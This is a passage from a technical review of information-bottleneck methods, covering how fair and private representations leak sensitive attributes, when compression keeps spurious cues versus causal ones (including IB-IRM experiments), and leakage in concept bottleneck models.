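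Moyer and colleagues tested this on Adult, a set of 45,222 US census records. The task was to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, and the sensitive attribute S was sex. Once the representations were learned, they trained new adversaries to predict sex from them. The strongest adversary was 77.6% accurate on Moyer and colleagues' representations, compared with 88% to 89% on those from two earlier methods. Always guessing the majority sex would have been 67.5% accurate. All three methods predicted income about equally well. In one of the earlier methods, the adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted sex badly, but a new one predicted it easily.

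The new method therefore reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Its bound also contains the unknown constant H(X|S), so a developer can lower the bound through training without knowing how many bits still leak.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, found a simpler objective for a known task. Their conditional fairness bottleneck minimises I(Z;S) + I(X;Z|S,Y), the sensitive and the irrelevant information, while keeping I(Z;Y|S) above a chosen level. The chain rule splits the total into exactly these parts:

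I(X;Z) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) + I(X;Z|S,Y).

Minimising the first and third parts while rewarding the second is therefore equivalent to maximising

I(Z;Y|S) − β·I(X;Z),

with β between zero and one. This is the ordinary bottleneck with one change, which is that information about Y counts only if S does not already supply it. In code, a developer takes VIB and gives s to the label decoder along with z.

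In the two-cue example, the permitted cue A matches Y 90% of the time and the forbidden cue S matches it 95% of the time. Without this change, no compression penalty selected A alone. Under the conditional objective, encoding S adds no information about Y because the decoder already has S, while encoding A adds 0.115 bits about Y for each bit encoded. An encoder that can only keep or drop whole cues therefore keeps only A when β is below 0.115 and drops both cues when β is above it.

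### A clean representation and a biased decision

Keeping A still exposes 0.416 bits about S. An encoder that can merge input combinations can do better by recording only whether A and S agree. This code is just as useful to a decoder that has S, because S and the agreement bit determine A. It takes only 0.584 bits and is independent of S.

But the agreement bit is also independent of Y, so it is useless for predicting Y without S. A decoder that has both will follow S, the more reliable cue, whenever the cues disagree. Its best guess is therefore always the forbidden attribute S, even though Z contains no information about S.

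Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022) make this point more generally in *FUNCK*. Giving S to the decoder lets an encoder achieve leakage at least as low as without it, but the information about Y in Z may then be accessible only to someone who has S. They also tried giving the decoder a neutral value of ½ for everyone instead of each person's real attribute. On four datasets, this consistently narrowed the difference in positive predictions between groups, with little or no loss of accuracy. With the agreement code, however, it would leave the decoder with no information about Y.

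They add that giving the sensitive attribute S to the decoder only makes it unnecessary for the representation Z to contain S. Something still has to remove S from Z, and given the dispute over training phases, there is little reason to rely on ordinary training to do so. The conditional fairness bottleneck uses a compression penalty for this.

### Sharing data when nobody knows the task

A hospital that wants to publish patient records may not know what researchers will use them for. The privacy funnel, an older objective for such cases, minimises I(Z;S) while keeping I(X;Z) above a chosen level. It therefore rewards information about the input, whereas a bottleneck penalises it.

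If leakage and retained information have equal weight, the objective becomes I(Z;S) − I(X;Z) = −I(X;Z|S), and the leakage term drops out. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid this with the conditional privacy funnel, which sets a minimum for I(X;Z|S) rather than I(X;Z). In practice, it is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and its decoder also receives s.

On Adult, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) predicted sex from these representations with 60% to 64% accuracy, below the 67% achieved by always guessing the majority. Accuracy was 79% to 95% with two earlier methods, probably because their encoders took S as an input and passed on some of that information. A random forest also did poorly on representations from the conditional fairness bottleneck, predicting sex with 62% accuracy, compared with 98% for an early fairness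 method by Zemel and colleagues.

An accuracy at or below the majority rate does not prove that the information is gone. If 60% of low earners and 85% of high earners were men, the best guess would always be "man", so knowing a person's income would not improve accuracy, even though income would reveal something about sex. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' own estimates of I(Z;S) were small but above zero. Because I(Z;S) is an average, a small value can also hide serious harm to a few people. If both sexes are equally common, a representation that reveals the sex of one person in a hundred with certainty, and nothing about the rest, leaks only 0.01 bits on average.

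Machado de Freitas and Geiger compared the objectives more broadly, in more than 6,000 trained models on four tables of personal data (two censuses, credit records and criminal records). They trained linear classifiers and random forests on the finished representations and found substantial leakage. As expected, the privacy funnels leaked more than the conditional fairness bottleneck, because a representation that can reconstruct most of the input has more room for S and everything that correlates with it. The conditional fairness bottleneck usually gave the smallest differences between groups, but it discarded most of the input and was useless for other tasks. Very wide representations tended to leak more without predicting much better.

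### Seven datasets before and after censoring

Song and Shmatikov (2019) ran the best-known test of whether such methods work on images and text as well as tables. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, they trained networks on seven datasets and tried to infer an attribute that was not part of the task.

| Dataset | Contents | Task | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Records of 55,000 patients | Whether an index of mortality risk is above zero | Age, in nine ranges |
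| UTKFace | 23,000 faces | Gender | Race |
| FaceScrub | 74,000 faces of 500 people | Gender | Identity |
| Places365 | 73,000 photographs | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene |
| Twitter | 46,000 tweets by 151 users | Author's age | Author |
| Yelp | 39,000 reviews by 137 users | Review score | Author |
| PIPA | 60,000 photographs of 2,000 people | Identity | Whether two heads come from the same photograph |

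The attacker sees the last hidden layer and has a separate set of examples with known attributes, half the size of the training set. Song and Shmatikov trained an attack network on these examples, first against ordinary models and then against censored ones. Adversarial censoring used an adversary with the same design as the attack network. Information-theoretic censoring used Moyer and colleagues' objective. Song and Shmatikov report no results for it on the two text datasets. Figures below are accuracies in per cent, and "guessing" means always choosing the most common attribute.

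| Dataset | Task, uncensored | Task, adversarial | Task, information-theoretic | Attribute, guessing | Attribute, uncensored | Attribute, adversarial | Attribute, information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 84.3 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| UTKFace | 90.4 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| FaceScrub | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
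| Places365 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Twitter | 76.2 | 58.0 | – | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |
| Yelp | 57.8 | 56.8 | – | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | – |
| PIPA | 77.3 | 52.0 | 29.6 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

Adversarial censoring barely hid age on Health or identity on FaceScrub, and it lowered task accuracy on Twitter by 18 points. The information-theoretic method hid more on three datasets while lowering task accuracy by less than two points on each. On PIPA, it ruined task accuracy and still leaked more than the adversarial method.

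Some of this leakage was unavoidable. Song and Shmatikov describe the attributes as statistically unrelated to the tasks and report a Cramér's V (a measure of association from zero to one) of at most 0.15 for six datasets. This looks wrong for three of them. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, so identity determines the label and Cramér's V should be one. The same applies to scene types in Places365 and, if each author has one age label, to authors on Twitter.

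The leakage floor is therefore well above zero on those three. Knowing a yes-or-no label can at most double the accuracy of guessing. On Places365, that means an accuracy of up to 2.7%, so the label alone could explain the 2.3% that remained after information-theoretic censoring. The 10.6% on FaceScrub is far above the corresponding limit of 2.8%.

On UTKFace, gender and race are nearly independent, so a gender classifier does not need to encode race. Yet with both methods, race could still be predicted from the representation far more accurately than by guessing. Song and Shmatikov suggest that this may be intrinsic, because there may be no features that reveal a face's gender without its race. The last layer, at least, does contain such a feature, the classifier's own yes-or-no answer, which reveals little about race unless the classifier makes very different errors for different races.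 It is difficult to train the model to discard everything else in that layer, which has 64 numbers for a one-bit task. Sending only the answer would also defeat the purpose of one privacy scheme that Song and Shmatikov consider, in which a phone computes the representation and a remote server does the remaining work.

### Stronger censoring and unseen attributes

Giving the adversary more weight in training did not weaken the attack. On FaceScrub and Twitter, task accuracy fell while the attack did about as well as before, and on UTKFace and Yelp the attack improved. Song and Shmatikov think the adversary's term may have dominated training.

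With the information-theoretic method, a larger β reduced the attack's accuracy but could also stop the model from learning its task. A larger λ, the weight meant for the attribute, made three models fail at their tasks without hiding the attribute any better. This is probably because λ also multiplies the reconstruction term, which came to dominate the loss and kept information about the input in Z. In the main experiment λ was a hundredth of β, so nearly all the pressure to remove information came from general compression.

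Censoring the last layer also left sensitive information readable in the earlier layers. When Song and Shmatikov censored the first layer of the FaceScrub model at full strength, its task accuracy fell by 45 points. They found that an attacker could still recover some of the censored information, and could recover more after adversarial censoring than after information-theoretic censoring.

A targeted penalty needs training examples in which the attribute varies. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then applied them to faces of four races. Their attack identified race with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as for a model trained on all four. Adversarial training could not have prevented this, because race did not vary in the training data and the adversary would have had nothing to predict.

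A general compression penalty needs no race labels, but it would not give a guarantee either, because it limits only an average over the training inputs.

### Taking the method apart on graphs

Hiding an attribute is harder when the data describe a network of people. A graph neural network computes each person's representation partly from the people connected to them. Friends often share attributes such as ethnicity, so the model can still infer S from a person's friends after S is deleted from that person's own record. Zhang and colleagues applied the conditional fairness bottleneck to such networks in a method called GRAFair.

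*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends it with FairMIB, which separately encodes people's own features, their connections, and the features that spread to them from their neighbours. Each encoder has a compression penalty, the label decoder receives S, and another term makes the three codes for the same person similar.

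On Pokec-z, a sample of a social network, the rate of positive predictions differed between groups by 4.21 percentage points with an unprotected model and by 0.69 points with FairMIB. Without the compression penalty, FairMIB's gap nearly quadrupled. On Bail, which contains records of criminal defendants, the gap grew by more than 30% when Liu and colleagues removed the conditional part of the objective. Both increases fit the derivation above, in which compression removes information and the decoder's access to S determines which information the model does not need to encode.

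However, the evidence for compression is limited. Removing the encoder for connections widened the gap on Pokec-z even more, by over 380%. The tests also measured differences in predictions, not whether a probe could read S from Z. In the same comparison, GRAFair narrowed the gap on Pokec-z to 1.41 points but did not narrow it on a second sample of the same social network, where the gap was 3.22 points with GRAFair and 2.83 with the unprotected model.

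A small gap can also mean that a model hardly distinguishes between people. On a set of German credit records, FairMIB had a gap of 0.38 points, an accuracy of 70.2% and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82.5%. About 70% of the people in these records are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would have no gap, an accuracy of about 70% and an F1 score of about 82.4%.

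### Audits with stronger probes

Chouldechova and Roth warned in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) that someone given a "fair" representation might recover the sensitive attribute with a more powerful model than the representation's makers had used to hide it. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues tested this in *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) by fitting 110,000 models to find sensitive information in supposedly fair representations. They fitted the models with automated machine learning, which searches through many kinds of classifier for the best one.

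Cerrato and colleagues conclude that methods without noise or rounding have serious problems removing sensitive information, even when they look fair at first. This fits evidence, from the dispute over training phases, that noiseless networks can push codes closer together without erasing the differences between them.

*FairSplit* (2026) shows the same gap between kinds of probe in a current method, which divides a representation into a "sensitive space" and a "fair space" and gives the final classifier only the fair space. With features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, linear probes identified the sensitive attribute from the fair space with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe with two hidden layers recovered the attribute in every setting.

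These probe results also set a limit on fairness. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on the two groups. A probe is itself a yes-or-no classifier built on Z, and the difference between its rates of "yes" in the two groups is

gap = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

If a probe has 64% balanced accuracy, some classifier built on Z would therefore violate demographic parity by 28 percentage points. The intended classifier may have a much smaller gap, but whoever shares the representation cannot control what others train on it.

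The same formula turns a limit on the gap into a limit on every probe's balanced accuracy. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) presents a method that lets the user choose a maximum gap and a confidence level. The method guarantees with that confidence that no classifier for any later task will exceed the gap. With a limit of 10 points, no probe could have a balanced accuracy above 55%. As with most statistical guarantees, this holds only if the people who later use the system resemble those in the data.

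### Perfect privacy

The strictest option, called perfect privacy, is to require I(Z;S) = 0 exactly. Sometimes this leaves nothing useful in Z. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues prove that if the encoder receives only X, and X and S have a certain one-to-one relationship in their probabilities, a Z that contains no information about S also contains none about X or Y. In the two-cue example, if the encoder receives only A, which is binary and correlates with S, any information about A is also information about S, so a private Z has to be constant.

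An encoder that sees both cues can do better. With the weaker forbidden cue, which matches Y 80% of the time, A points to "yes" for 74% of the people in one group and 26% in the other. The encoder can randomly change some codes from "yes" to "no" in the first group and from "no" to "yes" in the second until half of each group has a "yes". Z is then independent of S and predicts Y with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 90% using A alone. This is the highest accuracy possible for any perfectly private representation of these cues. If the forbidden cue is 95% reliable, the highest possible accuracy with perfect privacy is only 54.4%.

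This encoder has to use S to hide it. Two people with the same A can get different codes because they belong to different groups, which a developer or a court may find as objectionable as the original bias. Deleting S from the input avoids this but makes a useful private representation impossible in this example.

*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) combines perfect privacy, I(Z;S) = 0, with a limit on I(X;Z). It uses an existing result that a useful private representation exists only if probability can be shifted between inputs in a way that changes the probabilities of Y but not those of S. Because the paper treats perfect privacy as a constraint, a developer doesn't have to find a penalty weight large enough to push the leakage to zero.

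Zhong and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges under certain conditions, although its solution may violate the constraint slightly. The algorithm requires a finite list of possible inputs and the exact probability of every combination of X, Y and S. A statistical office might have these for a small table, but nobody has them for photographs or text.

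## Spurious features: when compression picks the right cue and when the wrong one

A developer can impose perfect privacy only on an attribute that somebody has named. Developers often discover spurious features only after a model fails, so nobody may have named them beforehand. In the standard example, an image model learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. It then mislabels a cow on a beach. A compression penalty doesn't need a list of such features, so it would be especially useful here if it reliably discarded them.

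The two-cue example in the first section showed that compression may keep the wrong cue. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) works out when compression keeps the right cue and when it keeps the wrong one in linear models. The paper also combines compression with invariance, which handles some of the cases where compression fails.

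### Training environments and invariance

An environment is a setting that produces its own data, such as one hospital or one camera. Ahuja and colleagues assume that certain features, such as the animal's shape, predict the label in the same way in every environment. They call these features invariant, and in most of their examples the invariant features cause the label. A spurious feature's relation to the label can change between environments. The aim is to train on a few environments and keep the worst error low across all environments, including new ones.

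Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to keep models from relying on spurious cues. IRM looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. Suppose a number Y equals its cause plus noise with variance σ², and a spurious cue equals Y plus noise with variance one. The best prediction gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the cue a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 1 in one environment and 2 in another, the best weights are ½ and ½ in the first and ⅓ and ⅔ in the second, so no single pair is best in both. If the representation contains only the cause, the best weight is one in both. IRM therefore drops the cue, although using it would improve predictions in both environments.

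The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice IRM adds a penalty to the loss. If a classifier is optimal in an environment, multiplying its output by a scaling factor cannot reduce the loss there. The penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to that scaling factor, which is zero at the optimum.

### A cue that only repeats the cause

Whether compression helps depends on what the spurious cue adds to the invariant features. Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. The label may still contain random errors, as long as nothing in the input predicts them. If the rest of the input does add information, the invariant features are partially informative.

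Their simplest fully informative case has two binary features. The cause is a fair coin flip, and the label equals it. The cue matches the cause with probability p, which is above one half and varies between environments. A linear classifier that gives the cause more weight than the cue classifies every combination of the two correctly. A classifier with weights of 1 and 0.5, for instance, is optimal in every environment, so IRM cannot rule it out, however many environments are used in training.

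This reliance on the cue does no harm while the cue is always 0 or 1. But if a new environment sets the cue to −2, the weighted sum when the cause is 1 falls from at least 1 to 0. That is below the classifier's threshold of 0.75, so the classifier gets the label wrong.

Compression solves the problem. Keeping both features takes h(p) + log 2, where h(p) is the coin entropy from the first section, or 1.469 bits when p is 0.9. Keeping either feature alone takes log 2, or one bit, but only the cause gives zero error. The cause alone is therefore the smallest representation that predicts perfectly, and the cue is redundant in the first section's sense.

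### A cue that predicts better than the cause

The second example has the opposite outcome. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two fair coins, so it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Random errors then reverse the label with probability q. The cue is a copy of this final label, with its own errors at a rate c that varies between environments but stays below q. Storing both coins takes two bits and storing the cue takes one, so compression favours the cue.

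The difference in size can disappear, because an encoder that can merge combinations could store just the XOR of the two coins, which takes one bit, like the cue. With q at 25%, that bit would provide 0.189 bits about the label. If c is 10% in one environment and 20% in another, and the two are equally common, the cue provides 0.390 bits across both. Compression would still favor the cue, because it predicts the label better at the same size. This is the case from the first section in which no compression penalty selected the permitted cue alone.

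An invariance constraint can exclude the cue here. When the cue is 1, the label has a 90% chance of being 1 in the first environment and an 80% chance in the second, so no single predicted probability is correct in both. The constraint has to apply to probabilities rather than best guesses, because the best guess in both environments is to follow the cue.

A third example contains one cue of each kind, a noisy copy of the cause and a noisy copy of the label. Invariance excludes the copy of the label but permits the copy of the cause, which compression then removes. This motivates the combined method, IB-IRM, which selects the representation with the lowest entropy among those that are accurate and invariant. Dropping the invariance constraint gives IB-ERM, or compression alone. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training.)

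### What the theorem guarantees

Ahuja and colleagues generalise these examples in their fourth theorem. Its first half covers classification with fully informative features. The label follows a linear rule on the invariant features, and random errors reverse a fixed share of labels, below one half. The theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The invariant features stay within a bounded range in training, with a gap on each side of the true boundary between the classes.
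- In new environments, they take only values that also occurred in training.
- Each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded noise that averages zero.

Under these conditions, compression achieves the lowest possible error in every environment, with or without the invariance constraint, even if the spurious features take entirely new values. Ordinary training and IRM do not achieve this.

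The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. A classifier that uses a spurious feature adds that feature's noise to its output, which raises the entropy, although it could get the same signal from the invariant features without the noise. The second assumption is needed because many boundaries fit the training data equally well when there is a gap between the classes. If new cases can fall inside the gap, no algorithm can determine which boundary is right.

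The second half covers linear regression with partially informative features. There, IRM succeeds with or without compression, while ordinary training and compression alone fail. IRM requires sufficiently varied environments, and the number of environments must be more than twice the number of input dimensions. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, that means at least 1,569 environments.

Since developers usually do not know which half applies, Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combined method, the only one that succeeds in both.

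### The penalty in practice

Entropy is hard to optimise, so they trained with the variance of the representation instead. Among all continuous distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so limiting the variance also limits the entropy. The loss, summed over environments, is

prediction loss + λ·(IRM penalty) + γ·Var(Z).

Variance is a loose substitute for information because it falls when a network merely scales its representation down, a change the next layer can undo. The binned estimates in the dispute over training phases have the same problem.

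The penalty may also help by speeding up training. In the two-feature example, gradient descent eventually reaches the ideal classifier without any penalty, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, for p = 0.9 and one choice of γ, by the time training with the penalty has reduced the cue's weight to 0.1% of the cause's weight, ordinary training still has it at 9% or more.

The first tests used small linear problems. Example 2 is an artificial version of the cow and camel problem with fully informative features. The background matches the animal 95% to 99% of the time, and its signal is a hundred times as strong as the animal's. In Example 3, the invariant features are weak and only partially informative, while the spurious ones point in a different random direction in each environment. The table shows error rates on data without the spurious correlation, where guessing gives 0.50.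 The last column shows the error rates of a model trained without the correlation.

| Problem | Training environments | Ordinary training | Compression alone | IRM alone | Compression and IRM | No spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
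| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Compression alone solves Example 2, as the theorem predicts. The combined method solves it with three environments but nearly fails with six, which weakens the case for it as a safe default. Tuning may explain the failure, because the same 20 random trials were used to tune two penalty weights instead of one. On Example 3, every method performs close to chance with three environments. With three random directions, there is almost always one linear rule that fits the spurious features in all three environments, so those features can look as stable as the cause.

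The image tests included two versions of coloured MNIST digits. In the fully informative version, the model identifies the digit, and each digit usually appears in a particular colour in training but not in the test. In the partially informative version, the model predicts whether the digit is below five, and 25% of the labels are reversed at random. The colour is matched to the labels after these reversals, so it predicts them with 80% to 90% accuracy in training, against 75% for the shape. In the test, the colour's accuracy is only 10%. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photographs of wild animals, and the COCO test places objects on coloured backgrounds. Figures are accuracies in per cent.

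| Test | Ordinary training | Compression alone | IRM alone | Compression and IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, partially informative, tuned on test-like data | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Coloured digits, partially informative, tuned on training environments | 17.2 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
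| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

On the fully informative digits, compression raises accuracy by more than 11 points but leaves it far below the 99.0% of a model trained without the misleading colours. It is also unclear how much information the penalty removed. The penalty applied to the layer before the output, and training used no weight decay, so the last layer could undo a change of scale without increasing the loss.

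On the partially informative digits, compression alone scores 50.2%, up from 16.8%, but a model that ignored the image would also score about 50% on this two-class problem. The good results for IRM depend on choosing the penalty weights with data from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues used data from the training environments instead, every method relied on the colour.

The remaining gains are less certain. The Terra Incognita figures come from a single test location and three runs per method, and the results for ordinary training varied by several points. Ahuja and colleagues did not tune the penalties for COCO. They treat both datasets as fully informative because they assume the people who labelled the images did not rely on the background.

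### When the cause takes more bits than the cue

Besides full informativeness, the theorem assumes that the cue is a noisy function of the cause. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that the combined method can fail without this second assumption. In one of their examples, the cause takes six equally likely values, −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and its sign determines the label. The cue is a single number whose sign also matches the label in every training environment. Within each environment, the cause has an entropy of 2.6 bits and the cue one bit. Both predict perfectly and pass the invariance test, so the combined method selects the cue because its entropy is lower. In the test environment, the cue's sign is reversed, and the model gets every case wrong.

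The entropies differ because the method extracts features linearly, so it cannot keep only the sign of the cause. A more flexible encoder could, but then the cause and the cue would each have one bit of entropy, and the objective would not favor either. Deng and Jia argue that cues that perfectly separate the training classes are common in high-dimensional data, such as images, when there are few environments.

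In their experiments, compression helped on one problem and hurt on another. With three training environments, the penalty cut the error from 0.45 to 0.22 on a problem where the cause had lower entropy than the spurious cue. On the other problem, the cause had higher entropy than the cue but separated the classes by a much wider margin. There, compression raised the error from 0.18 to 0.50 when added to ordinary training, and from 0.21 to 0.50 when added to IRM.

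Deng and Jia use human judgment to identify spurious features. Their method extracts features with a compression penalty, then creates two versions of one example with those features changed to opposite extremes. A person judges whether the two versions deserve different labels. If they do not, the features are spurious, and the method removes them and starts again. On the second problem, this reduced the average error to 0.11, though results varied widely between runs.

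### Simple rules and small representations

Networks prefer simple cues even without a compression penalty. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined each image of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation and adversarial training did not change this. However, the 2026 paper reports that, judging by their highest-ranked components, trained networks do generally respond to the photographs.

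A compression penalty would not have corrected this preference, because the digit class and the vehicle class each take one bit to store and each provide one bit of information about the label.

The strength of a cue's signal also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with one cause, which always predicts the label, and one cue, which matches it with probability α. Whether the model favours the cue depends on whether

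(strength of cue) × (2α − 1) > strength of cause.

At α = 0.95, the cue needs to be only about 11% stronger than the cause. In Example 2, the left side is about 94 times the right, which helps explain why ordinary training did so badly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that standard image models can similarly rely on easily available cues more than their predictive value justifies.

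A preference for simplicity can also protect a model from spurious cues. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) used a single pixel in images of digits as a spurious cue. Stochastic gradient descent tends to learn the dominant feature first, while Muon, another optimiser, learns features more evenly. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

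Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such reversals with a different kind of compression. They count the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on N training examples. A learner that minimises the total switches from a simple rule to a more accurate, complex one when

N = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per example).

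If the complex rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples.

They tested this on digits that carried both a misleading colour and a watermark. The watermark predicted the label very well, but a network could use it only by memorising a bank of patterns. They estimated each rule's complexity by adding up the extra prediction error that a network makes while learning it. With little data, networks relied on the colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In the experiments with watermarks, they relied on the shape at first and on the watermark once there was enough data. Across many variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. More data can therefore stop a model from relying on simple shortcuts but lead it to use complicated ones. The theory treats each rule as using a separate feature,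 whereas real networks blend features and switch gradually.

This kind of compression is separate from the penalty on I(X;Z). The watermark rule is long and the colour rule is short, but the output of each takes one bit to store. Raising β increases the penalty on stored information without changing the penalty on complicated rules, so it does not directly counteract a network's preference for simple rules.

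A similar concern applies to language models. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) argues that rewarding only correct final answers favours shortcuts, though the argument assumes that shortcuts are much easier to learn than proper reasoning. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026), which itself uses a bottleneck, acknowledges that compression may discard robust features and keep simpler, spurious ones.

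### Later tests

The best later evidence for compression comes from *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a set of benchmarks for time-series data. On five real datasets, including brain recordings and sign-language videos, compression alone averaged 67.6% accuracy in new environments, against 66.4% for ordinary training. None of the other seven methods beat ordinary training on average. Compression helped most on sign language, raising accuracy from 53.4% to 57.3%, but it lowered accuracy on activity data from phones and watches by about one percentage point.

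In three artificial datasets from the same benchmark, a cue was more predictive than the cause in training and then reversed in testing. Every method scored about 10% when the researchers chose settings using data from the training environments, because the chosen models followed the cue. When they chose settings using the test environment, IRM reached 54.1% and compression alone reached 26.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

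Other results are mixed. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) reports 85.7% on the fully informative digits for a method that combines IRM with a conditional-entropy penalty, compared with 71.8% for the variance penalty. On the partially informative digits, the same method scored 17.5%, no better than the other methods. In *Wild-Tab* (2023), a benchmark for predicting numbers from tables, adding compression to IRM lowered the error in some comparisons and raised it in others.

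Yoshida and Naganuma (*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, 2024) compared how well several versions of IRM matched their confidence to their accuracy. The version with compression was the most consistent across environments, which they take as a sign that it learned invariant features. The result could also arise because a variance penalty limits a model's confidence everywhere, whichever features it uses. They also note that no version of IRM generally beats well-tuned ordinary training on accuracy in new environments.

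Recent tests on standard image benchmarks support that last point. DomainBed is a collection of datasets in which models train in some environments and are tested in a new one. In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), IRM averaged 66.9% across seven of these datasets and ordinary training averaged 68.7%, although IRM was about ten points ahead on coloured digits. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for ordinary training. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) trained only the part of the model after a fixed image encoder, and both methods scored 62.2% on PACS. The 2024 comparison covers 20 methods but neither of the two with compression, so it does not show whether adding compression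 would close the gap.

### Whether a developer can check in advance

Compression favours the right cue when the wrong one adds no further information about the label and predicting the label from the right cue requires less information. To check the first condition directly, a developer would have to measure both cues separately and test whether the wrong one still predicts the label once the right one is known. A developer who can do that has already identified the wrong cue and could use a penalty that targets it instead.

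How the labels were produced offers some indirect evidence. If people labelled photographs by looking at the animal, its shape probably contains nearly everything relevant to the label. Ahuja and colleagues believe that most human-labelled datasets are like this, with exceptions such as blurred photographs, where labellers may rely on the background. The assumption is much less plausible for recorded outcomes such as loan defaults, which depend on many things missing from an application form. A postcode may reflect some of those things in one city but not in another.

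Even good labels do not guarantee that compression will discard a spurious cue, because the cue is redundant only if the network fully captures the cause. A network that identifies an animal's shape with 90% accuracy can still improve its predictions by using the background. This may partly explain why compression left such a large gap on the fully informative digits.

Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem either. If the cue predicts well in all the training environments, the model that relies on it gets the best score, and a developer who chooses β by that score will select that model. Data in which the cue has changed, such as photographs of cows on sand, would expose the mistake, but someone would have to suspect the background before collecting them.

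## Concept bottleneck models: a narrow layer that still carries extra information

Concept bottleneck models are meant to base their decisions on features that people can name, which would make it easier to find out whether a model uses a spurious cue. One network, the concept encoder, converts the input into a score for each concept on a list, and a second network, the label predictor, receives only those scores. In the bird example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the encoder turns a photograph into 112 scores for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the label predictor uses them to choose among 200 species. In another example, the model grades knee X-rays using ten features, such as bone spurs.

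Users can also correct such a model. If it gives "black wings" a low score for a bird that clearly has them, the user can replace the score, and the label predictor recalculates the species.

Sex can affect a bank model's decisions even if the bank leaves it off the concept list, because the list limits the number of scores but not what each score contains. Researchers use the term "leakage" for any information in the scores beyond the named concepts.

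### Room in the decimals

Developers often train both networks together to minimise the classification loss plus λ times a concept loss, which is low when scores are close to one for concepts that are present and close to zero for those that are absent. Suppose a bird has black wings, and the encoder gives that concept a score of 0.99 if the bird is over water and 0.999 if it is over land. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, and if the two backgrounds are equally common, the average concept loss is only 0.008 bits. But the score also reveals a full bit about the background, which the label predictor can use to recognise waterbirds. This may reduce the classification loss by far more than 0.008 bits.

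A layer with few units can still carry extra information. If a computer stores each of the 112 scores as a 32-bit number, the layer can hold 3,584 bits. Identifying one of 200 species takes at most 7.6 bits, so a single score could hold a code for the species.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with artificial datasets in which the concepts carry no information about the label. A model with ordinary "soft" scores still classified the inputs with high accuracy. When the experimenters rounded the scores to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

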